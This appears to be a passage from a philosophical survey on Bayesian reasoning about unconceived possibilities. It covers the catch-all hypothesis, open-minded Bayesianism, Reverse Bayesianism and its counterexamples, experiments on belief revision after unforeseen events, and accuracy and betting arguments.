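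Ord and colleagues were right that someone should have estimated this number, but it is less obvious that 0.15% is too low. A flaw in a safety argument does not usually make its conclusion false, as the Brookhaven case shows. A disaster would also have required the collider to create black holes, and those black holes to survive and grow quickly. Ord and colleagues say that we have very little idea what the number is.

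They suggest reducing P(not-A) with further independent arguments, and praise Mangano and his co-author Steven Giddings for giving three. Several theories imply that small black holes decay at once. Black holes that did not decay would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they could not. Even then, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But arguments that rely on the same physics may well fail together.

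One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported figures at face value, the probability of catastrophe in the first example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the reported figure.

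### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science make the same division among theories. They add a catch-all hypothesis that none of the stated theories is true. Its prior corresponds to P(not-A) in the formula. Abner Shimony pioneered its use in 1970 as a way for a Bayesian scientist to remain open-minded.

A new theory takes its probability from the catch-all, a step that John Earman called "shaving off". Suppose a scientist has two theories with priors of 0.45 each and a catch-all with the remaining 0.10. A colleague proposes a third theory, and she decides to give it 0.04. The catch-all falls to 0.06 and the first two theories stay at 0.45, so she doesn't have to lower the probability of a theory that she still considers just as likely as before.

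Wenmackers and Romeijn report Earman's two objections to this. The first is that the reserve runs down: if every new theory takes half of what is left in the catch-all, the first gets 0.05 and the tenth gets about 0.0001, however promising it is. The second is that shaving off doesn't change the credences in the old theories, although real scientific revolutions do. When Einstein proposed special relativity, physicists lost confidence in the rival theories of Lorentz and Abraham.

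### What would an unknown theory predict?

A more serious difficulty appears when the scientist tries to update. Suppose she makes an observation that has probability 0.02 under the first theory and 0.01 under the second. To apply Bayes's theorem, she also needs its probability under the catch-all. If that is 0.01, the three products of prior and likelihood are 0.009, 0.0045 and 0.001. They add up to 0.0145, so the posterior of the catch-all is 0.001/0.0145, or about 0.07. The table shows the results for other values.

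| Probability of the data under the catch-all | Posterior of the first theory | Posterior of the second theory | Posterior of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.79 |

The first theory is twice as probable as the second in every row, but she can't say whether either is likely to be true. If the data can have any probability from 0 to 1 under the catch-all, the first theory's posterior probability can be anything from 0.08 to 0.67.

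In principle, the missing number is an average. It is the probability of the data under each unstated theory, weighted by that theory's share of the catch-all:

P(data given catch-all) = sum over all unstated theories H of P(data given H) × P(H given catch-all).

The probability of the evidence under the catch-all is sometimes easy to work out. Romanovskiy takes an example from the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush in which the only stated hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant. The catch-all is that she is not pregnant, and the probability of a positive test under it is the test's false positive rate. But if the stated hypothesis is the Standard Model of particle physics, the catch-all covers every alternative physicists have not thought of, and nobody knows what those theories predict about the decay of a particular particle.

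Simple rules for choosing the catch-all's likelihood have odd results. One is to use the average probability of the data under the stated theories, which Michael Strevens mentions and rejects. In the example this average is 0.015, so the catch-all's posterior is 0.0015/0.015, or 0.10, the same as its prior. If the average is weighted by the scientist's credences, no evidence can change her credence in the catch-all. Even if every theory on her list failed badly, she would have no more reason to doubt the list than before.

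Another rule is to give every possible observation the same probability under the catch-all, since one doesn't know what the catch-all would predict. For ten tosses of a coin, each of the 1,024 possible sequences then has a probability of 1/1024. But the fair-coin model makes the same predictions, so the tosses would raise or lower the probability of a vague suspicion that something strange is going on by the same factor as the probability that the coin is fair.

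When chance is involved, even the true theory may give the data a low probability. If a coin is fair, for example, any particular series of ten tosses has a probability of less than one in a thousand.

Any number she chooses may have to change when someone proposes a new theory. Suppose she gave the data a probability of 0.01 under the catch-all, which left her credence in the catch-all at 0.07. Her colleague's new theory gives the same data a probability of 0.5, and she decides that the theory should have had 0.04 of the catch-all's original 0.10. The new theory then made up four tenths of the catch-all, so the data had a probability of at least 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, under the catch-all. She now thinks her credence in the catch-all should have been at least 0.60. She has made no new observation and no arithmetic mistake, but she could not have known the right number without knowing what the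 new theory predicts.

### Comparing only the stated theories

Wesley Salmon concluded in 1990 that scientists should not try to estimate the probability of the data under the catch-all, which he called "utterly" intractable in all but form: the catch-all is equivalent to the disjunction of every hypothesis nobody is taking seriously, including those nobody has thought of. He proposed that they compare the stated theories with each other:

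P(T₁ given data) / P(T₂ given data) = [P(data given T₁) × P(T₁)] / [P(data given T₂) × P(T₂)].

The formula no longer includes the catch-all. In the example, the ratio is (0.02 × 0.45)/(0.01 × 0.45), or 2. Salmon thought this ratio was all that scientists needed, because he agreed with the historian Thomas Kuhn that they always choose between rival theories.

That describes a physicist choosing between two theories well. But the ratio is 2 in every row of the table, even though the right action differs between rows. If the catch-all has a probability of 0.07, she can reasonably carry on with the theories she has, but at 0.79 she should look for a new one. The people who had to decide whether to switch on a collider also needed more than a ratio, because they could have known that one safety argument was twice as likely to be sound as another without knowing whether either was good enough.

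### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the catch-all in the theory but do not assign it a numerical probability. Their approach, which they call open-minded Bayesianism, has a "vocal" and a "silent" version.

In the vocal version, symbols stand in for the unknown numbers. The catch-all has a prior of τ, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the data have a probability of x under it. The stated theories share the remaining 1 − τ. If the two theories in the example share it equally, the posterior of the first is

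0.01 × (1 − τ) / [0.015 × (1 − τ) + τ × x].

With τ = 0.1 and x = 0.01 this is 0.62, as before, but Wenmackers and Romeijn leave τ and x unspecified. The ratio of the two theories' probabilities is still 2 because the unknown terms cancel.

In the silent version, the scientist doesn't mention the catch-all. She makes every probability conditional on one of the stated theories being true, so the first theory has a posterior of 2/3 and the second 1/3. These look like ordinary Bayesian results, but she can learn only the ratio of the two theories' probabilities from them.

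The two versions differ more when a new theory arrives. A vocal Bayesian splits τ into a prior for the new theory and a smaller unknown prior for the new catch-all, then runs all her evidence through Bayes's theorem again. A silent Bayesian, who has no τ to split, gives the new theory a posterior and scales down the others to make room, so it is unclear whether her earlier evidence has influenced that posterior at all. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which she stays silent while her list of theories is stable and becomes vocal whenever it changes.

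Their food inspector is silent while she compares only a careful kitchen with a careless one. When she thinks of contaminated test strips, she becomes vocal, gives the new hypothesis the same prior as the other two, and reconsiders her five positive results. Those results have a probability of 1 if the strips are contaminated and 0.00032 if the kitchen is careless, so contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as carelessness.

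An equal prior is generous for a hypothesis that she thought of because it fits the results. If she believes that only one batch of strips in a thousand is contaminated, and splits the rest of the prior equally between the two kinds of kitchen, contamination is still favoured, but only by about six to one. She can use the method to do this calculation properly, but she has to choose the prior herself.

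Reconsidering old evidence also answers Earman's second complaint, since the established theories can lose most of their support when a better rival arrives. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer his first complaint by arguing that a reserve of unknown size cannot run out. One can imagine τ as extremely close to 1, with all the stated theories sharing the tiny remainder. This removes the problem by leaving τ without a value, and they acknowledge that a scientist who did assign one would face the first complaint again.

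Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that the approach tells a scientist what to believe only on the temporary supposition that the true theory is on her list. It also has no rule for when to look for a new theory, although a very low probability for the data under every stated theory may prompt her to do so. They define the catch-all as every probability distribution over the possible observations that no stated theory produces, so the possible observations must be specified in advance. If those are only heads and tails, the catch-all does not cover a coin that lands on its edge, and they say that they have not dealt with changes to the set of possible observations.

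### De Canson's defence

De Canson thinks that these philosophers gave up on the catch-all too quickly. As she reconstructs their argument, we do not understand what the catch-all means, so we can't tell how it relates to the evidence and therefore can't give it a probability. They conclude that any theory that needs such a proposition must be rejected, including orthodox Bayesianism, which needs the catch-all to represent genuinely new ideas.

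Her main reply is that people can know a lot about a proposition without being able to spell it out. If the woman with the wrapped book knows that the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think that the book is something other than a novel or a collection of poems, even if she can't name another genre. Scientists can have similar evidence. Henri Poincaré described how theories went out of fashion after a few years and were abandoned one after another, and a physicist who knows this history might reasonably expect the current theories to fail too. The retraction rates that Ord and colleagues used are the same sort of evidence.

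De Canson also argues that ordinary hypotheses can be as hard to assess as the catch-all. If a physicist tells her that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, she understands neither of them any better than she understands "something else". Hypotheses can also be hard to assess when the evidence for two rival theories is unclear. If difficulty were a reason to exclude a proposition, Bayesians would have to exclude much of what they want to reason about.

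These replies refute the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable probability. But they work best for its prior, and the table, where all three rows start with 0.10, shows that a prior is not enough. If the woman with the book has noticed that about half of the unclassifiable books on the giver's shelves are thin, she can also say how probable a thin parcel is under "something else". Poincaré's physicist can infer from the history of physics that an unknown theory will probably replace the current ones, but he can't infer what probability that theory gives to the result of his next experiment.

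Someone in his position could use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose the two theories have equal priors, the catch-all has a prior between 0.05 and 0.20, and the probability of the data under the catch-all is between 0.01 and 0.5. The posterior of the first theory is then between 0.07 and 0.64. De Canson doesn't develop this option, but she thinks it deserves attention, and she finds it curious that several critics of the catch-all recommend ranges of probability for other hard cases. A range this wide accurately reflects his uncertainty, but it would not help him much with a decision.

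De Canson also defends the catch-all by arguing that a person already has a credence in it. A person's algebra is closed under "not", so if she has a credence in "novel or poems" she also has one in "neither a novel nor poems". This is the catch-all, and mathematically it is no different from any other negation. Most philosophers had assumed instead that Bayesian modellers add it to leave room for ideas the person might have later.

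Every growth in awareness is then a refinement, because a new idea always divides a proposition the person already had. She therefore keeps all her old propositions. Steele and Stefánsson, who let the whole space of possibilities change, agree that a single treatment of this kind would be far more elegant than their own.

### Does she really have a credence in "something else"?

Steele and Stefánsson nevertheless reject it, because they want to describe how things look to the person herself. To understand "everything else", she would need some idea of the complete set of possibilities, so that she could subtract her own. By assumption, she can't articulate some of these possibilities, and Steele and Stefánsson doubt that she has access to the complete set, or even that the idea of such a set is coherent.

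They admit that this worry may prove too much. Propositions can be more or less abstract, and people have credences in many claims whose meaning they could not explain, as de Canson's example of supersymmetry shows. So they accept that a person can have a credence in "something else", and their own model allows for one. But they deny that rationality requires everybody to have one, and they would prefer a model that leaves the question open.

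The algebra doesn't settle whether there is a catch-all, although de Canson's argument can make it look as if it does. Suppose the woman's only possibilities are "novel" and "poems". Her algebra then has four members: "novel", "poems", "novel or poems", and the contradiction. It is closed under "not", "and" and "or", but it contains no catch-all, because the negation of "novel or poems" is the contradiction, which has probability 0. Romanovskiy uses an example about restaurants to make the same point against an earlier version of de Canson's argument. To get a catch-all, we must also assume that the sample space contains everything that is possible, not only what the woman takes to be possible. De Canson acknowledges that she relies on this assumption, which is part of what she means by orthodox Bayesianism. Steele and Stefánsson reject it, so closure under "not" gives them no reason to change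 their minds.

A bet suggested by Strevens can't show which description is right, because both predict that the person offered it will refuse. Romanovskiy adapts the bet to a woman who is wondering where her partner will take her for dinner. She has thought of an Indonesian, a Surinamese and an Italian restaurant. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins nothing if they go to one of the three and loses everything she owns if they go anywhere else. If her credences in the three add up to 1, she should think the bet harmless, but she would refuse it. De Canson could take this as a sign that she had some credence in "somewhere else" all along. Romanovskiy replies that the offer put the idea into her head, so her refusal shows only what she believes after hearing it.

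Steele and Stefánsson seem to be right about a person who has never asked whether there might be some possibility she has not thought of. Giving her a credence of, say, 0.1 in the catch-all would not describe anything she thinks, and would make her later surprise look like the division of a doubt she already had. Their objection is much weaker once she has asked the question, because she can then understand "none of these" without being able to list what it covers. Any scientist who knows the history of her subject has asked it about her own theories. On either account she can have a credence in the catch-all, but she still has to decide how probable her data would be if it were true, and neither account gives her a way to do that.

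## How credences should change when new possibilities come into view

A person who thinks of a new possibility has to decide what to do with her old credences, whether or not she started with a credence in "something else". Suppose the woman with the wrapped book has a credence of 0.6 in "novel" and 0.4 in "poems" when she first hears of short stories. If she gives short stories 0.1, the other two must share 0.9, and conditionalisation does not tell her how to divide it. The best-known proposal is to keep them in the ratio 3 to 2, which gives 0.54 for "novel" and 0.36 for "poems".

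The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed this rule in 2013 and called it Reverse Bayesianism. The philosopher Richard Bradley defended a version of it in his book *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017).

### Keeping the old ratios

Write P for the person's credences before her awareness grows and P₊ for her credences afterwards. For any two old propositions A and B that had some credence, the rule requires

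P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If the old possibilities exclude one another and the new one excludes them all, the rule can be put another way. Keeping every ratio the same means multiplying all the old credences by one number, c. Since the old credences added up to 1, the new credences in the old possibilities add up to c. Call the disjunction of the old possibilities O. Then

P₊(A given O) = P₊(A) / P₊(O) = c × P(A) / c = P(A).

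Her new credences, conditional on the old possibilities, therefore equal her old credences. If she later learned that the new possibility was false, conditionalisation would restore her old credences. This is why the rule is called "reverse" Bayesianism, as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*.

In Bradley's example, a person thinks tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives her a credence of 0.4 that it will be rainy and cold, and 0.1 that it will be snowy and cold. She then realises that it might be misty, which we can treat as excluding the other four kinds of weather. If she gives mist 0.2, she multiplies her old credences by 0.8, so 0.4 becomes 0.32, 0.1 becomes 0.08, and cold rain is still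 four times as probable as cold snow.

If she had instead realised that the air might be humid, that would have been a refinement, and a credence of 0.2 in cold and cloudy weather would not have changed.

The rule does not require a credence of 0.2 for mist. It also allows 0.01, which would make the other two credences 0.396 and 0.099, or 0.5, which would make them 0.2 and 0.05. Karni and Vierø acknowledged that their theory does not predict the probability of the new events.

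Their argument for the rule starts from preferences. As *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) restates it, a person's preferences conditional on what she already considered possible should stay the same when she becomes aware of new possibilities. For example, before she thought of mist, she might have been indifferent between a bet that pays $10 if it is rainy and cold and one that pays $40 if it is snowy and cold. Neither bet pays anything if it is misty, so thinking of mist seems to give her no reason to start preferring one of them.

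The 2020 paper also covers discoveries that rule out an old possibility. An injured athlete is sure that without a painkiller he will be able to compete next year but not next month. With the painkiller, he thinks he has an even chance of being ready next month. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive, so taking it rules out next month and might mean he never competes again. In this version of the rule, he has to keep the ratios only among old possibilities that remain after the discovery. Only "next year" remains here, so there is no ratio to keep, and the rule allows any division of credence between "next year" and "never".

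Chakravarty and colleagues fill in some of the missing numbers by also assuming that the results of different actions are independent. Suppose an official is comparing two sources of natural gas. She believes that fracking never contaminates groundwater and that importing liquefied gas has a 0.1 chance of causing a fire. She then learns that fracking contaminates groundwater with probability 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism lowers her credence in "no contamination, no fire" from 0.9 to 0.72 and in "no contamination, fire" from 0.1 to 0.08. It does not determine how to divide the remaining 0.2, but adding independence gives 0.18 to contamination without a fire and 0.02 to both. She still has to get the 0.2 from somewhere else. Independence also fails in many cases. For example, Chakravarty and colleagues note that the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on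 how common the virus is.

### When a new idea bears on old ones

The argument from preferences assumes that thinking of mist tells the person nothing about rain or snow. Steele and Stefánsson give examples in which a new idea does bear on the old ones. In one, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he becomes convinced that the two are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise birthday party for him, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair less likely, relative to the two simply being good friends. This change seems reasonable, but it breaks the rule.

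Some made-up numbers show why the ratio changes. Suppose that before that evening he had a credence of 0.05 in an affair and 0.95 in friendship, and thought that a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 if there was an affair and 0.005 if there was not. Seeing the visit raises his credence in an affair to 0.84. He then thinks of the party, and gives it a 5% chance if the two are only friends. A secret visit would again have a probability of 0.5 if they were planning one. The probability of the visit, given friendship, is therefore

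0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.030,

about six times what he had thought. His credence in an affair falls to 0.47. The new idea has made one of his old hypotheses a better explanation of something he already knew.

The same thing can happen in a pure refinement. The filmgoer who was choosing between thrillers and comedies realises that the film's language might be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers. Suppose her credence in easy language is 0.8, and her credence in a thriller is 0.7 if the language is easy and 0.3 if it is difficult. Her overall credence in a thriller should then be 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, but if it was 0.5 before, the rule requires it to stay at 0.5.

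She already had most of what she needed for the inference, but she had never thought that language could make a film difficult. Steele and Stefánsson make this point in reply to the objection that she knew about the owner all along, so she should already have expected a thriller and is only correcting careless reasoning.

Another defence splits the change into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility, adjusting their credences in line with the rule, and then learns in the ordinary way. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens at the second step for the person to learn from. But the person may not need new evidence if they can reuse the old. In the party example, the man's credences from before that evening, 0.05 and 0.95, kept their ratio throughout, and only the result of updating them on the visit changed. He could apply the rule to those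 earlier credences and then update on the visit again, as the food inspector did with her five positive tests. The filmgoer could do the same with what she knows about the owner. Reusing the evidence preserves the rule in both cases, but it requires people to know what their credences were, or would have been, before they had the evidence.

### The other tenant and the other tails

Reusing old evidence does not help with two examples from Mahtani. In one, a visitor is staying with Bob, who rents a room in the flat where his landlord lives. She hears someone singing in the shower and has a credence of 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. Since Bob is a tenant, she also has a credence of 0.5 that a tenant is singing. Then it occurs to her that there might be another tenant.

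"Bob" and "a tenant" had equal credences, so the rule requires them to stay equal. But "a tenant" now covers both Bob and the other tenant, so the visitor must give the other tenant a credence of 0, which means being certain that he or she isn't the singer. Steele and Stefánsson state the rule only for propositions that exclude each other, but the result is the same. "Landlord" and "a tenant" exclude each other and cover every case, so they must both stay at 0.5. "Landlord" and "Bob" also exclude each other, so Bob must stay at 0.5 too, which again leaves 0 for the other tenant.

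A sensible visitor would lower her credences in the landlord and Bob equally. If she gives the other tenant 0.2, the result is:

| | Landlord | Bob | Other tenant | A tenant (either one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| After | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the second example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. The person watching believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she has a credence of 0.5 in heads, 0.5 in tails and 0.5 in the lion. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If she gives Stonehenge 0.2, she should take all of it from the lion:

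| | Heads | Lion | Stonehenge | Tails (either engraving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| After | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two "before" rows are the same, and so are the logical relations between the columns. But the visitor should keep equal credence in the landlord and Bob and raise their credence in "a tenant", while the person watching the coin should keep equal credence in heads and tails and lower their credence in the lion. A rule that uses only the old credences and the logical relations must treat the two cases alike, so it must get at least one of them wrong. The tables omit the relevant difference, which is that a fair coin lands tails half the time whatever is engraved on it, whereas another tenant is one more person who might be in the shower.

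### Attempts to repair the rule

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratio of credences in two propositions should stay the same only when the growth in awareness is evidentially irrelevant to them. Mist, for example, is irrelevant to the choice between rain and snow, but the party is relevant to the choice between an affair and friendship. Mahtani tests a formal definition from an earlier draft of their paper. Under that definition, the growth is irrelevant to propositions A and B if both exclude the new possibility, or if supposing the new possibility true would leave their old ratio unchanged.

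This gives the right answer in the shower case. "Landlord" and "Bob" both exclude the other tenant, so they keep their ratio, and "a tenant" can rise. But "heads" and "lion" both exclude Stonehenge, so they must also keep their ratio. If Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads and the lion fall to 0.4 each, and tails rises to 0.6. The person would then believe that a fair coin favours tails because she had learned about an engraving. One could still use "irrelevant" in its ordinary sense and judge each case separately, but then she would have to make the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace before she could apply it.

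Steele and Stefánsson also consider a weaker principle, Awareness Rigidity. It drops the requirement on ratios and requires only that the new credences, conditional on the old possibilities, equal the old ones. The two principles differ when an old proposition is true in some of the new possibilities. Suppose the filmgoer gave French and German credence 0.5 each, then thinks of dramas, gives them 0.2, and is sure that any drama would be French. French rises to 0.6 and German falls to 0.4, so the ratio changes. But conditional on the film not being a drama, the two are still equally likely, so she satisfies the weaker principle.

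The visitor in the flat satisfies it too, since she still thinks the landlord and Bob equally likely if there is no other tenant. The person with the coin violates it, because her new credence in heads, given that the coin shows heads or a lion, is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. The case of easy and difficult language also violates the weaker principle, which for a refinement says that no old credence may change. Steele and Stefánsson left open whether someone could rationally violate it in an expansion. It seems that someone could, if the Stonehenge case counts as an expansion, as it does relative to heads and the lion.

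Another defence is that old sentences express new propositions once awareness has grown. On this view, "they are having an affair" meant one thing before the man thought of the party and another afterwards, so the rule never required the two credences to match. Steele and Stefánsson call this ad hoc, and Mahtani warns that if every growth in awareness changed every proposition, the rule would have nothing to hold fixed and therefore no content.

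Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, develops this idea into a theory with two stages. The person first works out which of her new propositions correspond to which old ones (awareness revision), then assigns credences (belief extension). Roussos argues that a rule such as Reverse Bayesianism belongs to the second stage and needs the results of the first, and that it can deal with cases like Mahtani's once it is reformulated in this way.

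The separation could help in both cases. Before the visitor's awareness grew, "Bob" and "a tenant" were true in exactly the same possibilities for her. If she decides that her old possibility continues as "Bob", the other tenant is an addition, and she should lower her credences in the landlord and Bob equally. If the person with the coin decides that her old possibility continues as "tails", Stonehenge is a subdivision of it, and her credence in heads stays at 0.5. Both then follow the rule. But they get the right answers because they chose the right match, which they could not read off their old credences. Roussos's model leaves that choice to the person. He proposes that she choose conservatively, preserving earlier reasoning that the new idea has not disturbed, and describes the proposal as partial.

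Mahtani thinks the mistake came earlier, in assuming that a person has no attitude towards a possibility she isn't aware of. Suppose the singer shouts something that reveals there is another tenant. A first-time visitor who has noticed that the flat looks shared would be mildly surprised. An old friend who has often stayed there and never heard of anyone else would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so if neither had any attitude to the idea, their different reactions have no explanation. Mahtani suggests that they had different dispositions all along, perhaps even different credences. If new evidence prompts the new thought, ordinary conditionalisation, starting from those hidden credences, could account for the change.

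This account explains the visitors example well. It also explains the coin example, since the person was never disposed to think that engravings affect tosses. It works less well when someone changes her mind by thinking, without new evidence. Mahtani grants that this is a problem for Bayesians in general. She also says the account may not apply to radically new concepts.

### Extending first and updating second

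Reverse Bayesianism covers becoming aware of new possibilities without getting new evidence, but the two often happen together. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021) proposes a rule for such cases, called extended Bayesianism. The person first extends her old credences to the finer set of propositions without changing any of them, and then conditionalises as usual.

In Piermont's example, a patient has a credence of 1/2 in disease A and 1/4 each in B and C. His doctor tells him that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the tests rule out C2. If he splits the 1/4 evenly and then removes C2, he ends with 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1. A is still twice as likely as B, as it must be, because the news did not count against any part of either. But the even split is his own choice, and other ways of dividing C could put his credence in A anywhere from 1/2 to 2/3.

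The rule constrains the filmgoer less when the news could be true or false under each of her old possibilities. Suppose she learns for certain that the language is easy, having never thought about language before. If her credence in a thriller was 0.5, she can extend it so that nearly all the easy films are thrillers, or nearly none are, and her new credence can be anything from 0 to 1. Piermont regards this freedom as appropriate for news that amounts to a paradigm shift, but it means that the rule gives the least guidance when a discovery is most unlike what came before.

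Schipper's preliminary note *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* (2025) questions why a person should trust her old ratios once she finds that they rested on an incomplete set of possibilities. In the note, a person has several candidate priors and a second-order credence in each, and she acts on the most probable one. Suppose she gives 0.9 to a prior that treats a claim and its negation as equally likely, and 0.1 to a prior that favours the claim by two to one. She then becomes aware of a further distinction. The first prior can be extended in many ways, and she divides its 0.9 equally among ten, giving each 0.09. She considers only one extension of the second prior, which keeps its 0.1 and is now the most probable. Her odds on the claim therefore change from even to two to one, although every prior and the second-order credence followed Reverse Bayesianism.

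The switch depends on her acting on a single prior. If she averaged over her priors, as in Bayesian model averaging, her credence in the claim would be 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3, or about 0.52, before and after. Schipper's example is therefore a warning about choosing one favourite among many hypotheses, and it gives someone who uses all of them less reason to doubt the rule.

### Experiments with urns

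People may follow the rule even if it is not a general requirement of rationality. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2022), Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues report what they describe as the first experiments on how people form beliefs after unforeseen events. In the first, 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens and 36 marked 190. They did not know how many balls carried each prize. They estimated the probability of each prize and were paid in a way that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, showed that it held a new prize of either 15 or 375 tokens, emptied its 15 balls into the first urn, and asked for new estimates. About half of the participants had been told in advance that new balls might be added. The others had not, and had been told that the original urn held exactly two prizes.

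The experiment had four groups, one for each combination of warning and new prize. People lowered their estimates for both old prizes, but the average ratio between those estimates hardly changed, moving by between −0.04 and 0.02 (the true ratio was 0.67). Statistical tests found no systematic change in three of the groups. In the fourth, whose members had been warned and then saw the high prize, a test rejected a constant ratio, although the average change was under 0.01. Bayes factors between 6.6 and 16.4 favoured no average change in all four groups.

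Individual responses varied a good deal around the averages. Only 68 of the 343 people whose ratios could be compared kept exactly the same ratio. The rest raised or lowered it, mostly by a little, and these changes largely cancelled out. The experiment therefore supports the rule much better as a description of people on average than of each individual.

In the second experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick each made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns, and after every draw estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles were of each colour. The researchers had planned to recruit 300 people but fell short because of the pandemic. After correcting for the number of tests, Becker and colleagues found no significant change in the ratios when a new colour appeared. Two of the nine Bayes factors were too close to 1 to give much evidence either way. Many participants left their old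 estimates unchanged, which an on-screen button made easy.

The experiments also give evidence on whether people keep some credence for "something else". Before the surprise in the first experiment, 327 of the 344 people gave estimates for the two known prizes that left nothing for any other prize, including nearly all of those who had been warned. In the second, people answered an explicit on-screen question about colours not yet seen, and about a third still expected another new colour after the last draw. The urns and instructions also differed in other ways, but the contrast fits Romanovskiy's suspicion that asking about unlisted possibilities can lead people to consider them.

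These urns are the easiest case for the rule. The old balls stay where they are, so the ratio between them is unchanged, and anyone who understands the set-up can see that the new balls don't affect it. The participants faced nothing like the surprise party or the Stonehenge coin. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, adds a situation in which the old set-up might be replaced. Participants in that situation eventually gave up their old model for a completely different one. People seem to keep their ratios while they think the old set-up is still in place, and to abandon them when they doubt it.

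### Do the arguments for conditionalisation carry over?

Judgements about examples are one way to test a rule. Another is to ask whether the arguments that support conditionalisation also support some rule for awareness growth. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, takes six of them, three about bets or decisions and three about accuracy. All six support conditionalisation when a person gains evidence. When her awareness grows, they support different things:

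| Argument | If old possibilities split | If a new possibility is added |
|---|---|---|
| The plan with the best expected results | No constraint | No constraint |
| Avoiding plans that are sure to do worse | Old credences are an average of the possible new ones | The same |
| The new credences with the best expected results | Keep the old credences | No constraint |

Each row covers one argument about bets or decisions and one about accuracy. The first row covers the kind of argument that Greaves and Wallace gave. A person can work out the expected results of a plan only if each possibility settles which evidence she would get, and so which credences the plan would give her. Her possibilities don't settle which new ideas she will have, so she can't work out what to expect from a plan. One could calculate the expectation for her by extending her old credences to cover new ideas. That would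 favour keeping the old credences, but Pettigrew objects that it assumes her old credences are the right starting point, which is what it is meant to prove.

The approach in the third row does not involve plans. It uses the old credences to calculate which new credences are best in expectation. If a possibility is only split into finer ones, the old credences come out best, so she should keep them. If a new possibility has been added, the expectation cannot be calculated, because the old credences do not cover everything that could happen.

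Pettigrew thinks even the requirement to keep one's credences after a split is too strict. Suppose someone knows nothing about Jan's politics and has a credence of 1/3 in each of "liberal", "centrist" and "conservative". She then learns that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. She might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because she would have done so if she had known about them from the start. Her credence that Jan is a liberal would then rise from 1/3 to 1/2.

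This example is less convincing than the surprise party example. By the same reasoning, a list of ten kinds of liberal would raise her credence that Jan is a liberal to 10/12, and a list of ten kinds of conservative would lower it. Pettigrew replies that political categories have no fixed level, so there was no special reason to give the original three equal credence. That may be so, but it is as much a reason to doubt the new credences of 1/4 as the old credences of 1/3. The man who thinks of the party has a better reason to change his old credences, because his new idea explains something he saw.

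Pettigrew's diagnosis applies to both arguments, which depend on the assumption that a person's old credences still have authority for her when she chooses new ones. New evidence seldom removes that authority, since she had usually considered beforehand that she might get it. A new possibility is more likely to remove it, because she may realise that she would have set her credences differently if she had thought of the possibility earlier. Usually only some of her credences are affected. Learning of a new political position, for example, may unsettle her beliefs about Jan but not about the number of white rhinos. When the old credences lose their authority, the arguments do not establish what should replace it.

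A weaker betting argument does show that she can't ignore a new possibility. Suppose she keeps her three credences of 1/3 after realising that Jan might be a leftist. She will pay £1 each for three bets, one that returns £3 if Jan is a liberal, one if Jan is a centrist and one if Jan is a conservative. She breaks even if Jan is any of these and loses £3 if Jan is a leftist. Because she can lose but cannot win, she has a reason to give the new possibility some credence, though the argument doesn't determine how much.

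### Expecting to think of something new

The middle row of the table matters most to someone who expects her awareness to grow. Steele and Stefánsson find hardly any general rules for responding to a new possibility after someone becomes aware of it, but they think rationality places much stricter constraints on awareness growth that a person predicts. An argument of the kind Pettigrew describes shows how that could be true.

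Suppose the woman with the wrapped book has credences of 0.6 in "novel" and 0.4 in "poems". She is sure that by next week someone will have told her about a genre she has never heard of. She expects to give it a credence of 0.1 and to follow Reverse Bayesianism, so her other credences will fall to 0.54 and 0.36. Today she will pay $60 for a bet that returns $100 if the book is a novel, and $40 for one that returns $100 if it is poems. Next week she will sell them back for $54 and $36, losing $10 whatever the book turns out to be.

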